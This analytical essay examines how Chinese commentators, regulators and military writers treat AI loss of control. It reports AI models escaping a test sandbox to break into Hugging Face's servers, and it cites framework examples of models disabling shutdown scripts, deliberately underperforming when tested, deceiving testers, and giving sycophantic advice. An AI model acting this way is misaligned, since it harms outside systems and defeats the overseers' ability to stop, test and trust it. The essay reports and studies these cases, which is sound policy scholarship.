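In July 2026, AI systems from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July the *Qiushi* website published a commentary on the incident, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), about who should take the blame for AI's possible loss of control. The byline, Zhong Yan (钟言), may be a pen name, like "Zhong Sheng" in the *People's Daily*. The article originated on the website, so it carries less weight than one in the printed journal.

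Zhong retells OpenAI's account for a general reader. Two models were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the safety restrictions to measure the models' full ability but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of their isolated environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers.

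He explains why this could happen without malice, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make paper clips and which gradually turns the Earth into them. A capable system with one goal and enough tools will remove whatever is in its way. Checking that an AI's words are safe does not make its actions safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. Zhong concludes that developers need to think hard about an AI system's goals, permissions and boundaries.

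This is control of model behaviour, which is close to what AI safety researchers call alignment. It shows that the editors of a leading Party website understood the problem and were willing to explain it to readers in China. It is weaker evidence of the views of the leadership, whose own statements are much less specific.

Zhong is more cautious about how likely the danger is. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who warned that AI could threaten human survival. He also cites an opposing view from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks fears of an AI takeover project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong writes that a growing number of views nevertheless treat loss of control as a risk that "really exists" (真实存在). This describes a trend in opinion, though he plainly shares the concern.

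He answers the question in his title by blaming American policy. He argues that the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety, which is very likely to send AI off the rails, and he cites the break-in as his example. He also criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. His argument against the United States is weak, because by Zhong's own account the immediate cause was a laboratory's decision to loosen restrictions for a test, and a Chinese company running the same test could have had the same accident.

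Zhong writes that the answer is "never" (决不是) to refuse to develop or use AI, but to speed up governance along the way. He treats development and governance as parallel aims, and places China between Europe, which he criticizes for sacrificing innovation, and America, which he criticizes for neglecting safety. He says that neglecting safety leads to disaster, but not that such a disaster has weakened the United States, a claim that could have made safety a condition of advantage. He repeats Xi's words about keeping AI always under human control, and ends by opposing the use of "national security" to put one country's safety above another's.

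### The November warning about an "intelligence explosion"

*Qiushi* printed a stronger warning in mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the text describes an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which would make the passage a warning about rapid progress in general.

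jacquesthibs also reports a disagreement about how much the text matters. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. A more sceptical reader could take it as the journal's own view, with no change in policy behind it.

The two positions are compatible. Sheehan's point holds even if a scholar wrote the text, because editors who answer to the Central Committee still judged that Party members could read that AI might end human life. The sceptical point is about whose judgement the words express, which depends mainly on who wrote them. Only a speech by Xi would establish that he holds the view himself, but if ministries and provincial officials began to copy the wording, that would be evidence that the leadership had adopted the warning. For now, the text is better read as showing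 what the Party allows its theorists to say than what its leaders have decided.

The warning contains no call to slow down and no claim that a country must control AI to gain an advantage from it. The second point is easy to infer, since a country gains nothing from an AI that destroys everyone, but that reasoning applies equally to every country.

### Chen Yixin's six threats

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 he published an article under his own name in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the cyberspace regulator manages. His readers were therefore largely the officials who regulate the Chinese internet. NDTV Profit described the article as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

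Chen begins by calling AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and, as paraphrased in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026), the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He then lists six threats, with political security at the top. Others include dangers to critical infrastructure, data and the military.

Foreign enemies figure prominently in it. Hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society, which Chen calls "cognitive warfare". Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and attackers could use it to find flaws in computer systems and write malware. In each case the AI does what its user intends, so these threats would remain, and some would get worse, even if every model obeyed its operator perfectly.

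Chen therefore mainly wants control of information and society, and his first remedy is the Party's overall leadership. Puel (2026) reads the article the same way in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, the introduction to its French translation, which says the Party worries most about what AI could do to its command of politics. Chen's emphasis partly reflects his job as the minister in charge of counterespionage, so his article is poor evidence that other leaders care less about AI that misbehaves by itself.

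Chen also warns about the supply chain, where countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect or adapt. A country that depends on others for AI is exposed to all of these. His argument comes close to requiring a country to own its AI, and is obviously aimed at the United States.

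The article could also support the view that AI advantage depends on political control rather than technical control. Party doctrine ranks political security first, so a Chinese leader would presumably count an AI boom that weakened Party rule as a defeat, however much it added to the economy. This is probably the most plausible way to make control a precondition of AI power in official Chinese thinking. But it is an inference from the order of Chen's priorities, and it concerns the Party's power rather than the state's, since a state could lose its ruling party and keep its AI industry.

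### The foreign ministry and the call to slow down

Chen's article appeared the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow progress so that safety work could keep up. NDTV Profit found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and Chen did not mention the proposal.

Chinese newspapers had already reported fears of losing control of AI. On 10 September the *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within this decade. It took the story from the American outlet Axios and put the words "Doomsday Warning" in its headline. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig 2026) shows that Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, reposted the article. The *Global Times* does not speak for the government, but its report shows that editors were willing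 to cover the subject. The report presented the danger as a warning from American insiders about American technology.

The official reply to the slowdown came on Monday 14 September, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that American calls to slow AI innovation were "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival, according to Mint. The spokesman had some grounds for suspicion. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and urged Washington to keep its curbs on chip exports and use other measures to slow China. A Chinese diplomat could dismiss that as fearmongering about China and still take the danger of AI itself seriously.

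The ministry's tone softened within two weeks. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement of 26 September that China respected the American wording, that the two leaders had discussed AI in depth, and that countries should talk further and "seek consensus". The ministry did not withdraw its earlier criticism, but it had less reason to repeat it once the two governments were talking and the subject was no longer a proposal that came with export controls.

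The firmest commitment from this diplomacy is also the least documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. If Bessent described it accurately, the agreement limits how AI is used, and it is much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. "Involved" could still mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan in advance.

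### Whether the ministry contradicted the journals

In July a writer on the *Qiushi* website treated loss of control as a real risk, and in September a foreign ministry spokesman called warnings from abroad fearmongering. The two positions fit together if Chinese officials regard controlling AI and slowing it down as separate questions, which seems more likely than a contradiction or separate messages for two audiences. Zhong had already separated them in July, two months before Amodei's proposal, by calling for faster governance while opposing a refusal to develop AI. On the day of the "fearmongering" remark, the cyberspace regulator published a new edition of its safety framework, which warned of AI systems that deceive people.

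Still, the separation is less clear than it looks, because slowing down is different from giving up. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes Amodei proposing to build AI at a pace that would let safety work catch up. Zhong had also asked the world's leading AI companies to be prudent (审慎) in pushing research forward, which sometimes requires waiting. Their main disagreement is over whether governance can speed up enough to keep pace with the technology. Amodei thinks it cannot without a slowdown, while Zhong assumes it can and does not discuss what a government should do if its safeguards fall behind.

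The ministry's reply also bears on whether China treats control as a condition of advantage. A government convinced that uncontrolled AI brings no strength would have less to fear from a rival that raced ahead carelessly, and less to lose by pausing. The spokesman instead described a slowdown as a way to hobble China, which treats speed itself as a source of strength. The reply is not conclusive, because a country that is behind has good reason to refuse a slowdown that would preserve its rival's lead, whatever it thinks about control. Chinese researchers told the *Wall Street Journal* that they trailed American laboratories by months or more, and some thought the technology too immature for an existential threat to be close. If they are right about their own models, China could accept that control must come before power and still see no reason to stop yet.

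The Party press has published the opposite view. Early in 2026 the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who would rather slow down a little and make safety solid. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The editors noted that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

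## Rules and standards meant to keep AI under control

In the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force, Chinese standards experts wrote in 2024 that AI might one day escape human control. In 2026 they wrote in the same framework that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, and they asked whether people could keep up. The binding rules a Chinese company must meet before offering a chatbot to the public deal mainly with what the chatbot tells people. Officials are now drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which could make control of a system's behaviour a condition of selling it.

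### Who writes the framework

The framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee draws on many outside specialists and has published a new version during national cybersecurity week every September since 2024. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, according to the regulator's announcement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. For version 3.0 the committee turned to the regulator's research academy and its data and technology centre, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

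Companies do not have to follow any of the three versions. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 is a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products. Geopolitechs argues that the regulator has avoided new binding law since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

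The framework does lead to firmer rules. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework, and that some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But labelling concerns what the public sees and has little to do with whether a system obeys its operators.

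### From a future danger to a present trend

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people use it. The last risk in the second group, listed under "ethical risks", is that AI might become uncontrollable in the future. It might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The official English version calls this "a risk". As Reuters paraphrases it in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the Chinese makes the weaker claim that nobody could rule this out.

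The document matched each group of risks with technical measures, but it offered little against an AI system that tries to gain power. For ethical risks, it proposed that developers filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. It also called for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety and health. Elsewhere it told users in those fields to keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. These precautions are much better suited to ordinary breakdowns.

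Version 2.0, of September 2025, kept the list of dangerous abilities and added a possible cause: a sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond anyone's expectations, after which AI might start to acquire resources, copy itself and seek power (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The drafters moved this scenario from ethics to a new class of "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society. They also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), ten months before Xi spoke of loss of control in Shanghai.

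The countermeasures in version 2.0 fitted the danger better. Sheehan and Singer single out "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages of a system's operation. Version 2.0 also classed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as "loss of control", where version 1.0 had treated it as misuse. As in 1.0, developers were to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

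TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now includes the warning in its preface. It states that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It leaves open whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, but says the question calls for attention and vigilance.

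The drafters are more definite about individual models. They now include behaviour that departs from expectations among the risks inherent in models: a model may break rules to finish a task, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Still others broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, though the drafters name no company.

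This is a large change from 1.0, which described seizing resources as something a future, self-aware AI might do. The drafters now list it among the faults of present models, with no mention of self-awareness. The examples also expose a weakness in the previous year's "one-click control", because a switch is of little use against a model that can disable it. The drafters conclude that such behaviour creates new problems for controlling models, interrupting them and trusting their safety test results. "Controllable" here plainly refers to model behaviour. The drafters also blame insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training for models that fail to absorb safety rules. This use of the term is much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by alignment than anything in Xi's published speeches.

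The table compares the main changes. Its information on the safeguards and the number of grades in 3.0 comes from OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a Korean opinion column on the framework.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | AI already accelerates its own progress; reports of models that deceive testers and resist shutdown |
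| Where it appears | Last item under ethical risks | Derivative risks and a new principle | Preface, principle, model risks and derivative risks |
| Main safeguards | Emergency controls and human authorisation in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final human decision at critical stages | Identities and minimum permissions for agents, human approval of high-risk actions |
| Risk grading | A call to grade systems and register those above a threshold | Three factors: intelligence, type of use, scale of use | The same three factors, with five grades |

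Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times) that the English edition of 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western readers. If so, the warning might be partly for show. But TC260 also published the two earlier versions in English, and Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese agencies and companies, partly because the committee released it at a domestic event a week before the UN General Assembly. Version 3.0 came out at the same event. Still, diplomats used it at once. On 15 September, the day after he accused Americans of fearmongering, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new framework as evidence that China takes the risks seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

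### Supply cut-offs in the same list

The framework's list of inherent risks is limited as proof of concern about runaway AI, because it also covers supply disruptions. The last entry in version 3.0 is the danger that "certain countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The OhmyNews column calls this the most notable clause in the document, but version 1.0 had a nearly identical entry in 2024.

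The drafters' list of risks "inherent" in AI includes an American export ban, which is an odd example. Its inclusion shows that they do not separate control of models from control of supply as strictly as Xi did in April 2025, though they do not claim that either kind of control depends on the other. Remedying the chip shortage caused by a ban has an obvious connection with national strength, but remedying a model's deceptiveness so that China can trust it does not.

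The columnist goes further, arguing that Americans see the risk as technology escaping human beings, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. As evidence, the columnist cites entries in 3.0 on threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", cultural diversity and other matters that American documents leave out. This contrast is overstated, because the columnist also finds every American catastrophic risk in the Chinese list. The drafters kept political content on the list and added runaway models to it.

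### Grades, and the tests behind them

Under a strict system of grading, a developer would have to show that a high-risk model is controllable before releasing it. The framework has moved towards this but does not yet require it. In 2024 the drafters proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, for which they gave no figure, and requiring those systems to have safety protection throughout their life, from design onwards. This is the nearest any version comes to a condition on building AI. In 2025 they introduced the three grading factors in the table. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists this among the main changes in a text that otherwise kept the structure of 1.0. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a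 formal standard.

By version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the strictness of the measures should match the grade of the risk, according to officials in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. Li Yangchun of the regulator's research academy described three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check. He also praised regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new AI under supervision and with some tolerance for mistakes.

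Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer found that the measurement of AI risks was immature everywhere and that China trailed the United States in evaluating the most advanced risks. These gaps are a practical obstacle to requiring proof of control, since a regulator cannot demand proof that no laboratory knows how to provide. The lack of such a requirement therefore need not reflect indifference.

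### Wang Yingchun on human survival

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the most ambitious official reading of the framework. In a commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website, which Jiang summarises, he called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He wrote that its core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the higher aim was to hold the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

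Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, described the new principle similarly and thought it should guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. The regulator presumably found Wang's reading acceptable, since it published his commentary. But Wang wrote as a researcher, and his words commit the regulator to less than its own documents do.

Those documents are more cautious than Wang about the core objective. Version 3.0, issued a year after his commentary, calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risks the starting point and ultimate goal, as version 1.0 did. The 2024 text promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 text, however, added threats to human survival and development, and called for research on shared international guidelines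 for catastrophic risks.

Wang's "bottom line" is a limit that nobody should cross. He describes what a country could lose if AI escaped control, but not what it could gain over rivals by keeping AI under control. This makes it harder to argue that he treats control as a condition of national power, even though he puts national security first among the things that control protects.

Version 3.0 comes closest to a conditional statement in its principle on risk, under which timely prevention is supposed to "better" protect and support innovation. Wen Yuheng made the point more strongly in his interview, saying that without safety, innovation could become a destructive force. Both statements treat safety as serving innovation, and neither mentions national strength. The full text of version 1.0 refers to "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but as one item in a list of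 things to safeguard.

### Rules for AI agents

Regulators have gone further with agents than with models in general. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines for agents. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The agencies count "operational loss of control" among the security risks, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Users should keep the final say over the decisions that an agent makes by itself, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that developers should tell them about those decisions.

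This covers both halves of Li Qiang's definition of loss of control, a straying system and a failure of human oversight. The guidelines also make the user the human in control, a point that Xi's speeches leave open. They are less clear about how much control is enough. An agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour, and a user who had to approve each one would gain little from using it. A user who approves only the goal has something like Li's "overall control" but may learn of a harmful step after it has happened. The OhmyNews column describes a compromise in an appendix to version 3.0, under which a person must approve an agent's high-risk operations. Under the same appendix, each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and operators are to cancel its credentials and clear leftover processes when they retire it.

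A duty to "improve" an ability is also a weak test, because a developer can get better at stopping its agents and still stop them unreliably. As reported, the guidelines set no level that a developer must reach before release.

An AI agent's actions can be traced only if the agent has an identity. On 26 June 2026 the market regulator announced seven national standards on connecting agents, which cover identity codes, identity management, how agents find and communicate with each other, and the tools they call. Xinhua's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026) presents them mainly as a help to business, since companies can reuse standard parts and bring products to market sooner. The standards also provide unified identity checks and tracing from start to finish. ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo helped draft them, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制*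 (2026), and the regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory "in due course". Here control and commercial growth support each other, although traceability helps investigators after an accident more than it prevents one.

A month later the national standards administration ordered work on a mandatory standard, "Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications". China Mobile, a state standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre lead the drafting, under the cyberspace regulator. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) attributes the need for the standard to risk spreading from what AI outputs to what it does on its own, including leaking information, exceeding its permissions, misusing tools and drifting from the user's intention. The standard will cover agents offered to the public and give regulators a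 legal basis for supervision, market access and technical testing.

China's Standardization Law forbids anyone to sell or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard. If the final text of this standard contains testable requirements on permissions and intervention, a company will have to meet them before it can offer an agent to the public. That would make control a condition for release, though still not for research. The drafters could weaken this condition by choosing requirements that every existing product already meets. According to the newspaper, they intend to leave "reasonable room" for innovation.

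The same article links governance to national strength more directly than any of the other texts. It argues that, at a critical stage of global competition over agents, the power to shape the rules has become one of the "core competitive strengths" (核心竞争力), the term Xi used for science and innovation in July 2026. It also calls the standard a way for China to gain a voice in international rule-making. This supports the narrower reading of Xi's wish to hold the "initiative" in governance, which is that he wants China to write the rules that other countries adopt. However, the claim is the newspaper's, and the article promotes China Mobile's work on the standard.

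### What companies must prove before release

The strictest existing check concerns public opinion. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The requirement therefore depends on the audience, so a laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally without meeting it, while a weak chatbot with many users would have to comply.

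The regulator's March 2025 safety standards reflect the same purpose, since political content heads their list of risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They expect that to continue, even with more attention to loss of control.

Content duties give the state some of the machinery it would need to control models' behaviour. A regulator that already handles model filings, examines test results and can keep a product off the market could add questions about deception or resistance to shutdown. Version 3.0 even uses "alignment" for both behaviour and content, meaning a model's absorption of safety rules and also its values, which it says false or biased training data can distort until the model produces illegal information. But passing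 today's tests shows only that a model avoids forbidden answers, and a model that does this perfectly can still exceed its permissions when someone gives it tools.

The regulator has at least discussed such cases. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, one of its senior officials, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems, Outlook India reports.

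### The five-year plan, the Cybersecurity Law and an AI law

China's higher-ranking texts are less specific about control. In its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI applications in industry. The next sentence sets a parallel aim of strengthening AI governance through better laws, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. Guo Jiakun gave foreign reporters almost the same list of laws, policies, norms and ethics in September 2026 when he explained how China keeps AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

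Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to the statute for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It sets no test that developers must pass, and it gives more space to building AI than to restraining it.

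China does not yet have a general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which is an early stage of lawmaking, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. They prefer to contain it with developer duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Officials who hold this view have less reason to write a law that would stop a company from training a model until it could prove the model was controllable. If they wanted such a law, they could start from the 2024 proposal to register systems above a capability threshold, which would tie a company's duties to the power of its model instead of the size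 of its audience.

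## Chinese military writing on control and combat advantage

Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have a practical reason to insist on control, because a weapon that ignores its commander can lose a battle. A few who write about AI describe human control as part of how to win. The more common argument for it is that only a person can be held responsible for the use of force, and two authors from the PLA's top academy have worried in print that keeping people in charge would weaken deterrence. Chinese diplomats present human control as a limit that every army should accept, but they have worded it so that it forbids few weapons an army would want.

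### "The way to win"

Chinese officers expect "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI sorts information, helps direct the fighting and runs many of the weapons. In 2020 Xi made "intelligentization" the last of three steps towards a world-class military, after modern weapons and the digital networks that connect them. The main public forum for the subject is *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. Its editors approve every essay, so the essays show what the military lets officers argue, which may differ from what it orders them to do.

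Li Jiyong's 2020 essay on the infantry, *把脉未来新型步兵特质* ("Taking the Pulse of the Future Infantry"), comes closest to stating a condition of victory. Li writes that people should control machines and machines should assist people (人控制机、机辅助人), while the force integrates its systems and concentrates their effect. He concludes that this 方是取胜之道 ("is the way to win"). The word 方 adds the sense of "only this", and *Red Flag Manuscript*'s editors used it in their own necessary condition. But human control is one item in Li's list, and he is writing about how soldiers fight, not what makes a country strong. He does not consider a machine that disobeys, and he gives no reason for his premise that people matter more as technology advances, which he calls beyond doubt.

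On the same page of the newspaper, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang make a similar claim about wargames and give an argument for it. Computers now run most simulations and leave people little room to intervene, which Hu and Wang think has made the results less useful. A computer handles movement and fuel consumption well, but someone must define every dimension of the problem beforehand. Hu and Wang want people to make the command decisions and to interrupt the simulation more often. Their evidence is thin because it consists mainly of famous rehearsals from before the computer age, such as the one for Pearl Harbor.

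A third essay on the page, *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the Risks of Intelligentization," 2020), implies the opposite. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei write that military AI is not yet strong enough for anyone to guarantee that it will be robust and predictable. They argue that governments will take the risk anyway, because AI helps to seize a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. The dilemma exists only if poorly controlled AI still brings an advantage.

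In June 2026 the newspaper published another article on whether commanders can trust what AI tells them, this time about models that bend the facts to suit the user. According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article called this a "severe threat" to command decisions and to teamwork between people and machines, because a model that endorses a plan the commander has already chosen will hide the alternatives. The likely results include miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

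The article treats this control of model behaviour as a matter of combat performance. Sycophancy is an unusual fault because a flattering model does not rebel against its commander. The Tsinghua CISS glossary of AI risks draws on a 2024 text on command and control for the idea that controlling something requires both an accurate assessment of it and the ability to correct it. A commander with a sycophantic adviser can still correct it but loses the accurate assessment he needs to know when to do so.

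### Studies that read these sources in bulk

Individual essays cannot show how common such views are. Four studies cover many more texts: *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024); *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025); *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026); and *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). None of them includes a count of statements that a force needs control to win, so their evidence on that point is indirect.

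| Study | Texts | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and war, 59 of them in detail | 2020–2022 | Read all 130 and logged the concerns in the 59 |
| Takagi | About 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory, 132 of them on AI | 2023 | Grouped the articles by theme |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked publications, with officers' statements and press reports | January 2024 – July 2025 | Read and synthesised them |
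| Lim | More than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, about 57,000 of them on AI, command or Party control | January 2018 – June 2026 | Counted combinations of keywords |

The 59 articles in Bresnick's sample come closest to making control a condition of advantage. Twenty are by people at PLA institutions and 16 by engineers or researchers in the defence industry. The writers thought that AI was fragile outside the conditions it was trained for, that enemies could poison its data, and that officers would not trust advice they could not explain. Bresnick reports their view that untrustworthy AI may be less effective in future wars, which implies that it would still be of some use. Most of them favoured developing the technology because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

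Bresnick also lists examples of the authors' statements about trust. Eight concern explainability, meaning whether people can see why a system reached its answer, and only two concern controllability. One of those two is about danger to society rather than performance in battle. These examples do not measure how often each worry came up, but they suggest that the authors thought more about whether an officer could rely on a machine's advice than about whether the machine would escape his control.

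Many of the same writers also feared losing control of a war itself. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises Bresnick's finding that Chinese defence experts worry about rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. This could happen even if every weapon worked as designed. Better control of each machine would not remove the danger if two armies' machines reacted to each other faster than their governments could respond.

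Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found *PLA Daily* writers divided about how long people would stay in charge. Some warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions and called for human supervision. Others expected AI to take over in stages, first handling questions about past wars, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions throughout a battle. Some thought that AI might surpass most commanders and that only another AI could then defeat it. This view is hard to reconcile with the belief that human control brings victory, at least once AI dominates decisions. Others argued that people would remain the decisive factor in war for the foreseeable future.

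Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's dangers. Wang and colleagues, who read mostly later texts, found little attention to uncontrolled AI agency, escalation or political instability. The difference is probably due in part to the choice of texts, because speculation about runaway weapons fits more naturally in essays on military theory than in research on logistics or data links. Concerns may also have changed as officers moved from imagining AI in war to buying and installing it. Wang and colleagues did find concern about more ordinary problems: scarce data, commanders who do not understand AI, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons" that narrow what a decision-maker sees. They caution that journal articles may not represent what units do.

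### Responsibility and the Party's command

Lim counted articles in the Chinese military press that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems also rose over that period, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that stated this principle grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Still, writers did not drop the principle as their enthusiasm for AI grew.

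Chinese military writers usually defend human command on moral and legal grounds. In Lim's account, *PLA Daily* writers argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war, since nobody can hold an algorithm to account. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the newspaper's article of 31 December 2024 described AI as lacking self-awareness and argued that it should remain a tool under human judgement. The article also claims that commanders are more effective when they work in tandem with AI. This second argument supports treating human command as a condition of victory, but only until machines fight better alone. Accountability would still be a reason to limit their use after that point.

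The Party's command of the armed forces comes up less often in these arguments than an outsider might expect. Lim found that articles defending human command in operational terms outnumbered those invoking Party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against reading too much into the ratio because the PLA is the Party's army, so an officer who defends the commander's authority is also defending a chain of command that ends with Xi. Keyword counts also measure only how writers phrase a principle.

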